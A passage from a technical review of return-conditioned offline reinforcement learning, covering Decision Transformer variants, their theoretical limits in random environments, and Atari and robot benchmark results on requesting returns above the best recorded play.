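In the gambling task, one action always pays 1, while another sometimes pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. The data came from random choices, so an ideal model asked for a return of 1 would take the gamble a third of the time and average −0.17. The trained model did about as badly. The Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four is less certain, because the paper's text gives its best average as 0.2, not 0.8.

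ESPER needs a good model of the environment's behaviour, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. It also doesn't solve the problem of unseen requests, because Paster and colleagues' theorem covers only goals that the behaviour policy sometimes reaches. ESPER can even turn a seen request into an unseen one. With perfect clusters, it would label every gamble in the two-button game 0.1 and every safe press 0.9. The highest label would fall from 1 to 0.9, so no recording would match a request for 1.

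Randomness doesn't always hurt performance this much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a simulation of a shop that prices perishable stock over 20 periods while demand varies at random. RvS earned 97.0% of the best possible average, plain imitation 96.8% and the Decision Transformer 96.3%. The recorded prices were already close to optimal, so requesting a high return could add little, and the data contained few bad gambles to copy.

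### Retraining on the model's own episodes

A model that plays, adds the new episodes to its data and trains again can still fail to correct its mistakes. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen even with exact calculations and unlimited data. The paper studies requests to reach a particular state, but its analysis also covers returns if the state includes the score so far.

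In their example, the agent makes one move and has to reach one of two states, chosen at random. Each state has a matching action, which leads there with probability 0.6 and to the other state with probability 0.4. The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. But among the episodes that ended in a given state, only 60% used the matching action. The retrained model therefore takes the matching action 60% of the time, and its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Even an agent that starts with the best policy drops to 52% after one round of retraining, and further rounds leave it there.

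Schmidhuber anticipated the difficulty. He reserved this version of the algorithm for deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns instead of actual returns elsewhere. Later authors used actual returns in slightly random environments anyway, often with good results.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated training finds optimal policies in deterministic environments. For important special cases, it also proves that the resulting policies are close to optimal in environments close enough to deterministic. Around some random environments, however, a tiny change in the odds can cause a sudden jump in performance. Adding some random actions to the policy after each round allows a general proof for nearly deterministic environments, but it also keeps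 the policy from becoming fully optimal.

### A deterministic game that needs ten billion episodes

Coverage remains a problem even when the environment has no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic game in which the number of episodes required grows exponentially with the game's length.

In the 20-step version, the first move leads to one of two paths, and the behaviour policy takes each half the time. On the better path, one action gives a reward of 1 each time the player repeats it, but the behaviour policy chooses it only 10% of the time. On the worse path, the corresponding action gives a reward of 0.5, and the behaviour policy chooses it 50% of the time. Any other action ends the rewards for the rest of the episode.

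A return of 5 requires five rewarded steps on the better path and ten on the worse path. The chance of five in a row at 10% is 1 in 100,000, while the chance of ten in a row at 50% is about 1 in 1,000. The worse path therefore produces a return of 5 nearly 100 times as often, so a model asked for 5 will almost always take the worse path. The bias grows with the requested return, and at 8 the ratio is about 1,500 to 1.

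Only a request above 10 favors the better path, because the worse path can't return that much. But the behaviour policy gets a return above 10 in fewer than one in $10^{H/2}$ episodes, which is one in ten billion when $H$ is 20. A return of 15 is therefore almost certainly absent from any dataset with fewer than $10^{H/2}$ episodes. A network that extended the pattern in its data would then take the worse path with even more confidence when asked for 15, although only the better path can produce that return.

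A method with a value function can solve this game from far less data than a return-conditioned model. In about one episode in 20, the player takes the better path and then chooses the rewarded action. These episodes show that the action gives a reward of 1 and that the player can repeat it. The method can then calculate the value of repeating it many times, even if no recorded episode does so. A return-conditioned model learns from the totals of whole episodes, so its training data must include the full run of repeated actions.

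Coverage matters for learning in general, not just in this game. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the return that a trained network loses relative to the ideal model by

$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L},$$

where $L$ is the network's average prediction error on the recordings (measured as a KL divergence, the distance between two probability distributions) and $C$ measures how much more often the ideal model visits a state than the behaviour policy does. Here $\alpha$ has to hold at every state, not only at the start. The reason for dividing by $\alpha$ is that an average can hide large errors on rare returns. If only 1% of episodes earned the requested return, a network could respond to it very badly and still have a low average error.

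### Why conditioning can't stitch in general

The most promising target above the dataset maximum is the highest return achievable by joining parts of different trajectories in the data. However, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove by counterexample that return conditioning can fail to achieve it even with unlimited data.

The game has two steps. From the start, one action leads to a junction and the other leads away from it. At the junction, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Half the recorded players who begin at the start go to the junction, but they always choose the action that gives 0 there. Other recordings begin elsewhere and show the action that gives 1. A perfect player would go from the start to the junction and collect the reward, but no recorded episode does this.

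Every recording that begins at the start has a return of 0. A request for 1 there gives 0/0, even though 1 is an ordinary return in the dataset as a whole. A request for 0 is defined, but the model then goes to the junction only half the time. When it does, the subtraction rule keeps the request at 0 because the first move gives no reward, so the model chooses the action with no reward. To get a return of 1, the user would have to request 0 at the start and raise the request to 1 at the junction, which the consistency condition forbids.

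A longer context makes this problem worse. The Decision Transformer's input includes earlier steps, so its prediction at the junction can depend on whether the player came from the start or from elsewhere. No player in the training data who came from the start earned 1, so even requesting a higher return at the junction wouldn't help.

The counterexample concerns ideal models, and a neural network might still generalize usefully. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a plane with a wall. In the easier dataset, the point moves up from the start in some recordings and from the left side to the goal in others. RvS combined the two kinds of path almost as well as the value-based methods did, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The harder dataset adds recordings in which the point moves right from the start, away from the goal, and RvS failed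 on that dataset too.

RvS therefore achieved a requested return that no recording beginning at the start had reached. But the high request doesn't seem to have guided its first moves. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the network copied what most players did until it reached an area where the recordings showed how to earn the reward. This worked only when most players went to that area. Later methods restore stitching, the ability to combine parts of different recordings, by adding a value function.

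### Three reward designs for the same recordings

Another experiment with the moving point isolates the effect of return coverage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues placed a goal in the middle of the plane and recorded random walks that drifted towards the top right. They scored the same kind of walks in three ways, which changed how common high returns were without changing how hard it was to move around.

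The dense design gives a reward of 1 per step inside the goal and gradually less farther away. Many walks get some reward, and the returns show which ones came closer. The return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as IQL, a value-based method. The sparse design gives a reward of 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else. The models did worse with this design, although any walk with a positive return had at least visited the goal.

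The third design, called the "ring of fire", subtracts 1 for each step taken in a ring around the goal. The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually loses more than it gains. Few if any recordings have a positive return, and neither the Decision Transformer nor RvS achieved one.

The choice of request probably doesn't explain this failure. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried RvS at 80%, 100% and 120% of the maximum return, and the Decision Transformer at six requests from 0 to 300, and reported the best result for each. Under the ring of fire, 300 was far more than a random walk was likely to earn, and requesting it didn't lead the model to the goal. Extrapolation didn't help in this direct test of unseen requests, though the test covered only one small environment with three training runs per method.

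### Comparison with percentile cloning

Percentile behaviour cloning has nearly the same formula. Its ideal imitator also rescales the behaviour policy, but uses the probability of earning *at least* a threshold return rather than *exactly* the requested one. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for this method.

Asking for at least a given return, instead of exactly that return, can reduce the damage from luck. In the two-button game, 55% of the recordings earned 0.9 or more, and ten out of eleven of those used the safe button. A model that imitates those recordings averages about 0.83, while a model asked for exactly 1 averages 0.1. The advantage disappears if the experimenter keeps only the top 5% of recordings, since all of those are lucky gambles.

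Percentile cloning also avoids the problem of unseen returns, because its threshold always comes from the data. But, as in Breakout, it discards every episode below the threshold. In the game with two paths, the threshold would have to select about one episode in ten billion. A return-conditioned model keeps all the episodes, but its task is harder because it has to learn a different policy for each return.

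The theory therefore supports conditioning on returns when the environment is close to deterministic and good episodes are reasonably common. Conditioning can also beat value-based methods when there is little training data. On a benchmark with only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the Decision Transformer did better than the value-based methods, which are often unstable with so little data. With 5,000 expert episodes, the value-based methods caught up.

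### What the theory leaves open

All of these theorems assume that the behaviour policy sometimes earns the requested return. When it never does, they neither guarantee success nor prove failure. The counterexamples don't rule out success either, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues acknowledge, because an out-of-range request could still work if the network happens to extrapolate well.

Srivastava and colleagues' ball example shows how much the response to an unseen return depends on the network. Suppose the recordings contain hits of strength 1, 2 and 3, which produced speeds of 1, 2 and 3. One network learns to output a strength equal to the requested speed. Another learns the same rule but never goes above 3. Both fit the recordings perfectly, and the ideal formula gives no basis for choosing between them. When the requested speed is 5, the first network hits harder than any recorded player,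 while the second repeats the strongest recorded hit, so its speed plateaus at 3.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that generalization is more likely if the network can represent only a small and well-structured set of policies, because low-return episodes can then inform its behaviour at high returns. The ball is such a case if the network can only learn straight lines. In the game with two paths, though, a simple network that continued the trend would make the wrong choice. Whether extrapolation helps depends on whether the pattern the network tends to learn matches the game beyond the recorded returns, and the recordings alone can't show that.

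## Multi-Game Decision Transformers and scores above the best recorded play

A model can avoid most requests for impossible scores by choosing the target score itself. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network to play 41 Atari games without a user supplying a target. At every step, the network predicts how many more points it is likely to score, a program picks one of the higher predictions, and the network acts as if a user had asked for that score. Lee and colleagues report that the network played above the level of its training data, and in some games beat the best recorded score.

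### The recordings and the order of the tokens

The data come from the same DQN logs that Chen and colleagues used. Lee and colleagues took 46 games in which DQN plays far better than chance and held five back to test how quickly the model learns a new game. For each of the other 41, they used two training runs. Each run has 50 snapshots of the agent taken as it learned, with a million steps of play per snapshot. That makes 100 million steps per game, 200 times as many as Chen and colleagues used, and 4.1 billion in all. They filtered nothing out, so the data include clumsy early play as well as skilled late play.

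The network processes only four frames of a game at a time. Each frame contributes 36 image patches, a return-to-go, an action and a reward, so the input sequence has 156 items, or tokens. Every reward becomes −1, 0 or 1. Each return-to-go is a whole number from −20 to 100, which gives 121 possible values.

The original Decision Transformer places each return-to-go before the screen image. Lee and colleagues place it after the image and before the action. A transformer predicts each token from the ones before it, so their network can estimate from the screen what the player went on to earn. If the screen shows one life left, for example, the network might predict a low return. The network assigns a probability to each of the 121 return values, and it learns these probabilities with the same cross-entropy loss as the actions.

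### How the model chooses its request

If the program sampled returns directly from these probabilities, the model would play about as well as the average recorded player. Lee and colleagues therefore tilt the probabilities towards high returns before sampling. With $R$ for the return-to-go, the rule is

$$\log P(R \mid \text{expert}) \;=\; \log P(R) \;+\; \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} \;+\; \text{constant},$$

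where $P(R)$ is the network's own prediction, $R_{\text{low}}$ is −20, $R_{\text{high}}$ is 100, and $\kappa$, which sets the strength of the tilt, is 10. The program samples a return from the tilted distribution, and the network then gives its action probabilities for that return.

The formula combines Bayes' rule with the assumption that the probability of expert play grows exponentially with the return. Lee and colleagues adapted it from a method for steering language models, in which a classifier detects whether the text has a desired property. They used the exponential assumption instead of training a classifier to recognize expert play. The paper calls the whole procedure expert action inference, and its distinctive part is expert-return inference, the choice of the return. The same exponential weighting appears in KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which rewards high returns but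 penalizes departures from a reference policy.

Suppose the network considers only four returns possible from the present screen.

| Return | Network's probability | Multiplier from the tilt | Probability × multiplier | Chance of being the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 28 | 14 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 341 | 102 | 9% |
| 80 | 0.19 | 4,160 | 790 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 22,026 | 220 | 20% |

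The most common return, 20, ends up with almost no probability. A return of 100 has the largest multiplier but still ends up less likely than 80, because the network gave it such a low probability to begin with. A return with probability zero would stay at zero whatever its multiplier, and a return outside the token range, such as 120, can't be chosen because it has no token. The method therefore favors returns that are both high and likely.

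The program repeats this process at the next step instead of subtracting the reward from the old request. It might request 80 at one step and 50 at the next. If the model loses a life, the predicted returns should fall, which lowers the requests. Unmet requests don't accumulate as they do under the subtraction rule.

In the paper's supplement, Lee, Nachum and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no $\kappa$. The program draws 128 returns from the network's prediction and requests the highest. (Other methods use regression to estimate the highest return that the data support.) In the example above, at least one of the 128 draws would be 100 about 72% of the time, ignoring a temperature setting that adjusts the probabilities. The tilt requests 100 only 20% of the time. Despite this difference, the two rules worked similarly well in the games.

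### How likely is "likely"?

The worked example gives most returns a probability of exactly zero, but a neural network of this type always leaves a little probability on every token. The multipliers are large enough to make that matter. If the network puts almost all its probability on 20 and one in a million on 100, the tilt raises the probability of 100 to about one in 1,300. A game can last for thousands of steps, so the model could sample 100 at some point.

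Lee and colleagues reduce the risk by sampling only from the highest-scoring tokens, in what they call the top 85th percentile. They don't specify in the supplement whether they make this cut before or after the tilt. A cut before the tilt would remove improbable high returns, but a later one might keep them.

Tatematsu and Wachi provide evidence of this risk in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*. They plot the tilted distribution at the start of two games and find that the rule might request returns between 60 and 100, which no recorded episode of those games earned. Other games in the training set produce such returns, and a network trained on 41 games may not fully distinguish between them. The method can therefore request a return never recorded for the current game, although this is a side effect of imperfect prediction.

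The fixed range causes a different problem in high-scoring games. Lee and colleagues chose −20 to 100 because it covers most of the returns in the data, but their histograms show episode returns above 100 in 22 of the 41 games. Anything higher presumably becomes 100, so the top token means "100 or more". Enduro, a racing game that gives a point for each overtaken car, has recordings with returns of up to about 1,500. The model averaged 1,092.6 there without ever requesting more than 100. On a plot of requested against achieved return, the cap would make the model appear to far exceed its target.

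The tilt toward high returns is weak in low-scoring games, because each extra point multiplies a return's probability by only 1.087. In Gravitar, where the recorded returns reach about 6, the multiplier for the best return is just 1.6 times the multiplier for a return of zero. The model therefore plays Gravitar much as if it were imitating all the recordings, however good the best ones are.

### How ordinary requests can beat the best recording

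The two-room game shows how a model can exceed the dataset maximum without requesting a record score. One recorded player earned 8 in the first room and 1 in the second, another earned 2 and 5, and the third earned 1 and 1, so the dataset maximum is 9. Suppose each room involves a single decision, possible returns run from 0 to 10, and $\kappa$ is 10.

At the start, the recorded returns are 9, 7 and 2. Expert-return inference sets the request to 9 about 88% of the time, and the model then earns 8 in the first room, like the player whose return was 9. The subtraction rule would now lower the request to 1, and the model would play the second room badly. Expert-return inference instead uses what the players earned from the second room onwards, which was 1, 5 and 1. It sets the request to 5 about 96% of the time, and the total comes to 13.

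Both target returns, 9 and 5, appear in the recordings at the points where the model chose them. The model stitches recordings together because it picks a new target return at each step, not because anyone set a target of 13, which no recording reaches. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover systems that do this.

The network must also treat the second room as the same situation however the player entered it. Its four-frame memory probably helps, because frames from the first room soon drop out of it.

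Fresh requests don't solve every stitching problem. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' game with a junction, a model that reaches the junction can now request a return of 1 and collect the reward. But every recording that begins at the start has a return of 0, so the rule can't request more than 0 there, and the model still goes to the junction only half the time.

Chen and colleagues used the same method in their shortest-path experiment. Each move earned a reward of −1 until the walker reached the goal, so a point's return was the negative of the number of moves remaining. At test time, they biased the model's return predictions towards the highest values and had it generate moves to match. Although it had trained only on random walks, it could produce optimal paths. If the training walks from some point reached the goal in 3, 5 or 9 moves, the bias would favor a return of −3, but it couldn't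 produce a target of −2.

The shortest-path task has an advantage over most games, in that luck can't shorten a path. Where chance matters, expert-return inference has the weakness that the two-button game exposed. Combining the tilt with the formula for the ideal conditioned model shows why. The probability $P(R \mid s)$ cancels, and summing over all returns gives

$$\pi(a \mid s)\ \propto\ \beta(a \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\kappa R}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)\middle|\ s, a\right].$$

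The model thus rescales the behaviour policy $\beta$ by the average of an exponential of the return, and very high returns dominate that average. Suppose one action always returns 60, another returns 100 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and the behaviour policy chooses each half the time. On the Atari scale, the ideal model would choose the gamble 89% of the time, although it returns only 30 on average.

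Even with the tilt, the ideal model takes only actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes. Any score above the best recording must come from combining recorded actions better, from playing them more consistently, or from the network's generalization.

### Average scores against the dataset

Lee and colleagues score each game on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player gets 100%. They combine the games using the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The Multi-Game model scored 126% on this measure, against 101% for its training data. Separate networks trained on one game each did better than the Multi-Game model.

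The 101% appears to describe typical play in the recordings, so passing it doesn't require a score above the dataset maximum.

Network size also mattered. The network that scored 126% had 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while a version with 40 million averaged 95% over five training runs. Both networks used the same recordings and request rule, so the rule alone doesn't explain how the larger one surpassed its data.

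Lee and colleagues trained the larger network only once because a single run took eight days on 64 specialized chips. The five runs of the smaller version had a spread of 5 percentage points. If the larger network varies about as much, a gap of 25 points is unlikely to be noise.

Comparing the model with plain imitation better isolates the effect of requesting a high score. Lee and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size on the same recordings, without return tokens. By their count, the Multi-Game model beat this imitator in 31 of 41 games. In their supplement, the Multi-Game model has the higher average score in 35 games, though sometimes only slightly, as in Amidar (101.5 to 101.0). In Asterix it scored 14,706 to the imitator's 5,163. The imitator scored higher in Double Dunk, Ice Hockey and four other games.

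"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" also tests whether requesting a high return has any benefit beyond that of discarding bad episodes. Using the smaller network, it compares training on all episodes with training on the top 10% of each game by return. Plain imitation did better when trained on only the top 10%, whereas the return-conditioned model did better when trained on all episodes and then beat imitation of the top 10%.

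This is stronger than the corresponding Atari evidence from Chen and colleagues, whose filter left the imitator with very little data. Here, a tenth of each game's episodes still contains about 10 million steps, and filtering helps the imitator. The return-conditioned model still does better, which suggests that it learned something useful from the poor episodes. Lee and colleagues suggest that varied play teaches a network more about a game and the consequences of bad decisions.

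*Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Xu and Lee, 2022) states that the model can achieve any return in the range it saw during training, including the optimal return. The claim about the optimal return holds only if some recorded player earned that return, and the claim doesn't extend to returns above the range.

### The best games against the best recordings

Lee and colleagues compared the model's three highest-scoring episodes in each game with the highest score in that game's training data. They report a significant improvement in several games. Of their results, this one bears most directly on whether a return-conditioned model can exceed the highest return in its training data.

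The comparison favors the recordings, even though it uses the model's top three episodes, because the recordings contain far more episodes to choose from. The model played 16 episodes per game for its reported averages, and the top three presumably come from those. If an episode lasts 2,000 steps, the recordings contain 50,000 episodes, and the best score among that many will usually owe a lot to luck. A model that only played as well as the best recorded player would seldom beat that score in 16 attempts.

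However, the test conditions favored the model. Like Chen and colleagues, Lee and colleagues turned off randomly repeated actions during testing, in their case to reduce variation between episodes. The paper doesn't measure how much this raised the scores. A fairer comparison would also run the DQN agent without repeated actions.

Clipped rewards raise the same doubt here as in Seaquest. If the best training score were a sum of clipped rewards, the model would seem to beat it easily in any game that awards dozens of points at a time. Lee and colleagues must have had training scores in game points to place the dataset at 101% of human level. They probably used those scores in this comparison too, but their description of it doesn't give the unit.

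A few games avoid the problem because their points come one at a time. In Robotank, where destroying a tank earns one point, the model averaged 63.2, while the recorded returns reach about 80. In Enduro it averaged 1,092.6 against a recorded best of about 1,500. In Ice Hockey it lost by 10.1 goals on average, while the best recorded games ended close to level. The model's average was clearly below the dataset maximum in all three games, although its best three episodes could still have exceeded it.

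The comparison makes it plausible that the model sometimes scored higher than every recording of a game. It is not evidence that requesting a record score produces one, because the model selected target scores to which it assigned a reasonably high probability.

### Fitting the request to each game

Tatematsu and Wachi kept the trained 200-million-parameter network and changed only how it chooses its requests. Their objection to the original rule is that it uses one range and one exponential curve for every game, although many games never produce a return near 100. The Target Return Optimizer replaces the curve with counts from the recordings:

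$$P(\text{expert} \mid R)\ \propto\ \frac{\text{expert episodes with return } R}{\text{all episodes with return } R}.$$

An episode counts as expert if it comes from the last 10% of a DQN agent's training. Suppose 40 episodes of a game returned 60, and 30 of them came from this late period. A return of 60 then gets a weight of 0.75. If only one lucky episode early in training returned 90, a return of 90 gets a weight of zero. The highest recorded return is therefore not always the one with the most weight as a request. In Amidar, the weights are closest to a bell shape, so returns in the middle of the range get the most weight.

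The other change corrects the network's predictions where they disagree with the recordings. For the first 20 steps, the program uses the predictions as they are. It then measures the KL divergence between their average and the distribution of recorded episode returns, and adds 1 to get a number $\alpha$. From then on it adds the following to the logarithm of the expert weight:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log P(R)\;+\;\left(1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\log\frac{\text{episodes with return } R}{\text{all episodes}} .$$

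If the two distributions are identical, $\alpha$ is 1 and the network's prediction gets all the weight. With a divergence of 1, the prediction and the recorded frequency get equal weight, and with a divergence of 3, the recorded frequency gets three quarters of the weight.

Tatematsu and Wachi tested the changes separately and together on 39 of the 41 games, with 50 episodes per game. A score of 1 is human level. The last two columns show the number of games in which a method did more than 10% better or worse than the original rule.

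| Request rule | Interquartile mean | Games improved | Games declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.35 | | |
| Expert counts only | 1.61 | 12 | 9 |
| Corrected predictions only | 1.37 | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 1.73 | 14 | 4 |

The expert counts account for most of the gain. The correction alone has almost no overall effect, but it greatly changes the scores in particular games. In Krull, the score was 1.02 with the original rule, 0.99 with the expert counts and 6.38 with the correction. In Atlantis, the expert counts raised the score from 3.9 to 15.5, while the correction alone lowered it to −0.3.

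The reported gain of 28% depends on how one combines the scores. Averaging only the middle 21 of the 39 game averages gives 0.99 under the original rule and 1.10 with both changes, a gain of 11%. Part of the improvement may also come from comparison with an unusually weak baseline. In Krull, Lee and colleagues' average of 8,685.6 points corresponds to about 6.6 on this scale (taking 1,598 points for random play and 2,665.5 for a human), so the new rule's 6.35 only brings the score back to about what they had already reported. Scores also vary widely between episodes. In Atlantis, the new rule averaged 14.8 with a standard deviation of 19.7.

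The optimizer also applies its counts at every step, although they refer to the returns of whole episodes. Late in a game, when there may be only a few points left to earn, the counts still favor the return of a complete expert game. Only the network's prediction can lower the requested return, and the correction reduces that prediction's influence.

Even so, the experiment is useful evidence about requests for unprecedented returns, because it uses the same network and changes only the requests. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* attributes the improvement to keeping requests within the returns that each game's recordings contain. If requests above those returns had produced the original model's high scores, removing them should have made it play worse, but on average it played better. The expert counts also change the model's preferences among returns in the data,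 so the gain can't be attributed to the removal alone. A cleaner test would keep the original tilt and block only the returns missing from each game's data.

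## Experiments that train the model to follow the request

Tatematsu and Wachi left the network unchanged and improved the requests. Other researchers let the user choose any request and try to make the model earn exactly that return. This might be useful in a video game that needs one computer opponent to play at any level. If the opponent is asked for 40, earning 80 is as bad as earning 0, because both miss the request by 40.

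Success is usually measured by the gap between requested and achieved return over many requests. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the gaps. The root mean square error averages their squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For example, gaps of 0 and 20 give a mean absolute error of 10 and a root mean square error of 14.1.

Neither measure shows whether the model scored above or below the request, and both depend on the range of requests. Suppose a model follows every request up to the dataset maximum and then plateaus. Its error is zero if the requests stop at the maximum, but large if they continue to twice the maximum.

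### A separate path for the request

In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) looked inside the network for the cause of the gap between requested and achieved returns. They trained a Decision Transformer on medium-replay recordings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and tracked the return-to-go (the requested return minus the reward earned so far) during test episodes. It should end near zero, but for every request it fell in an almost straight line to far below zero. The model earned much more than requested and kept earning reward at nearly the same rate after reaching the requested return.

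Tanaka and colleagues then measured how much attention the network's first layer gives to each item when it chooses an action. Most of the weight went to the states and very little to the returns-to-go. The weights must add up to 1, so more weight on the states leaves less for the returns-to-go. Nguyen and colleagues had proposed that the Decision Transformer copes with absurd requests because it is free to disregard them, but Tanaka and colleagues treat that freedom as the fault to repair.

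Their network, RADT, separates the returns-to-go from the states and actions. Ordinary attention first runs over the states and actions. Each of these items then attends to the returns-to-go alone, so all the weight in this step has to go to them. Another component adjusts each state and action according to the return-to-go at the same step:

$$s_j' = (1+\gamma_j)\odot \mathrm{norm}(s_j) + \beta_j ,$$

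where $\mathrm{norm}(s_j)$ is the network's internal description of the state, rescaled to a standard size, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Two small networks compute $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ from the return-to-go. Both start at zero, so the request has no effect through this route until training gives it one.

For each dataset, Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced requests, from the 5th percentile of the recorded returns to the 95th. On their scale, the lowest request is 0 and the highest is 100. The table shows the mean absolute error for the Decision Transformer, then for RADT.

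| Robot | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 → 3.5 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 37.3 → 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 → 1.8 | 17.0 → 10.6 | 36.9 → 36.3 |
| Hopper | 12.2 → 4.4 | 12.9 → 4.8 | 16.3 → 6.5 |
| Walker | 8.1 → 4.0 | 17.2 → 11.0 | 23.6 → 10.8 |

The average error fell by about 45%, from 19.5 to 10.8. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 54.9%, which is close to the share of the error that remained. The method did worst on the medium recordings of HalfCheetah and Ant, which Tanaka and colleagues attribute to the extremely uneven distribution of returns in those datasets. Improving how the request passes through the model can't make up for a lack of examples.

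In Atari, the error fell from 20.4 to 10.4 in Pong and from 184.1 to 40.7 in Qbert. An average error of 184 is larger than the whole range of requests, so many of the achieved returns must have been far above that range. The cause is probably the same mismatch of units as in the original Atari results, because RADT builds on the Decision Transformer's public code. The mismatch doesn't affect Pong, so the Pong result is more reliable.

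None of these requests exceeded the returns in the data. When the aim was the highest possible score, RADT scored 42.8 on HalfCheetah medium, against 42.6 for the Decision Transformer. On Hopper medium it scored 93.7 against 67.6, but Decision ConvFormer, which replaces attention with a simpler filter over neighbouring steps, scored 92.5 there. RADT's main achievement is therefore a straighter curve below the plateau, and for Ant much of that comes from scoring lower when the user requests a lower score.

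### Requests under a safety limit

Missing a request matters more when the request is a safety limit. In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the total cost should stay below a limit on average. The Constrained Decision Transformer takes one request for the total reward and another for the total cost. Users typically set the reward request to the dataset maximum and the cost request to the limit.

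Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, plotted requested against achieved cost for such models. Some models exceeded the requested cost, some stayed needlessly far below it, and some did both at different requests. They leave the model unchanged and use trials to learn how its achieved cost varies with the requested cost.

The program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smooth function from a few noisy measurements and gives a margin of uncertainty for each estimate. It starts with a pair of requests known to be safe, and tries another pair only if the upper end of its estimated cost is below the limit. With a limit of 20, it may try a pair with an estimated cost between 11 and 17, but not one with an estimated cost between 15 and 23. After mapping the safe pairs, it searches them for the one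 with the highest reward.

In nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, this method was the only one of seven that stayed within the limit in every task. The same kind of model with the usual fixed requests exceeded the limit in two tasks, and in one of them its cost was more than twice the limit. Choosing the requests can also make a model less conservative. In a Hopper task, the average cost rose from 12% to 42% of the limit, and the reward rose from 0.68 to 0.83, where 1 is the best recorded reward.

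The goal here is to request a moderate cost, while the program still aims for the highest reward within that limit. It also needs trials in the real environment, and Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few may be unsafe.

Their theorem about the gap between requested and achieved returns resembles Brandfonbrener and colleagues' result. It assumes that the behaviour policy can earn the requested pair, and describes the gap as a small bias plus a smooth random function that shrinks as the number of recordings grows. The theorem gives no guarantee for returns higher than those in the data, and the average reward did not exceed the best recorded reward in any of the nine tasks.

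### Doctor and its second check

In *Double Check My Desired Return*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to get returns higher than any in the training data. They argue that the Decision Transformer earns the requested return only where the data contain many similar returns, and fails in the gaps between them and beyond the dataset maximum. Their system, Doctor, picks the candidate action whose estimated value is closest to the requested return.

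During training, the program hides random parts of the recorded sequences and the network learns to fill them in from both sides. The same network learns to estimate the value of each action. If $u$ is the amount by which the estimate falls short of the reward plus the estimated value of the next step, the loss is

$$\left|\nu - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right| u^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. For the walking robots $\nu$ is 0.7, so an estimate that is too low costs more than twice as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The estimates therefore lean towards the better continuations in the recordings.

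At test time, the program draws 300 numbers that differ from the request by at most 5% of the dataset maximum, and the network proposes an action for each. Suppose the dataset maximum is 100 and the estimates for three actions are 88, 97 and 104. A request for 100 selects the action estimated at 97, and a request for 150 selects the one estimated at 104, even though 104 is far below the request.

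The proof that this rule works at high requests assumes that it compares all possible actions using exact values. In practice, for a request of 150, the network generates 300 proposals from inputs between 145 and 155, none of which appeared in training. If those proposals are all poor, the check can only choose the least bad one.

For a moderate request, exact values would lead to odd behaviour. Suppose perfect play in a deterministic game earns 10 and the request is for 7. The rule would choose an action that lowers the best achievable total to 7, giving up 3 points in a single move. The agent would then have to play perfectly to meet the request.

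Pei and colleagues report mean absolute errors over several requests on the medium recordings. Removing the value check tests how much it contributes.

| Robot | Doctor | Without the value check | Without the random hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 16.2 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Hopper | 10.4 | 12.9 | 14.5 |
| Walker | 12.0 | 28.6 | 24.1 |

The check makes a clear difference for Walker and a smaller one for HalfCheetah. For Hopper, the difference is within the spread of the three training runs. On Hopper recordings without the best 10%, Doctor followed requests poorly with two candidates and improved steadily as the number of candidates rose to 300.

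To test requests above the data, Pei and colleagues removed different shares of the highest-return episodes from the Hopper and Walker medium-replay recordings. Doctor's returns matched the requested returns more closely than the Decision Transformer's, including "to some extent" above the new maximum. This is direct evidence that a model can achieve returns above those in its data, but Pei and colleagues show it only as plotted curves for two robots and don't report a separate error for requests above the maximum. MTM, a similar network without a value function, also matched requests more closely than the Decision Transformer, so some of the improvement comes from training the network to predict hidden parts of episodes.

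Doctor's highest scores suggest that its plateau moved up. On the full medium recordings, it averaged 48.4 on HalfCheetah against 42.0 for the Decision Transformer, 85.6 against 65.2 on Hopper, and 81.1 against 74.5 on Walker.

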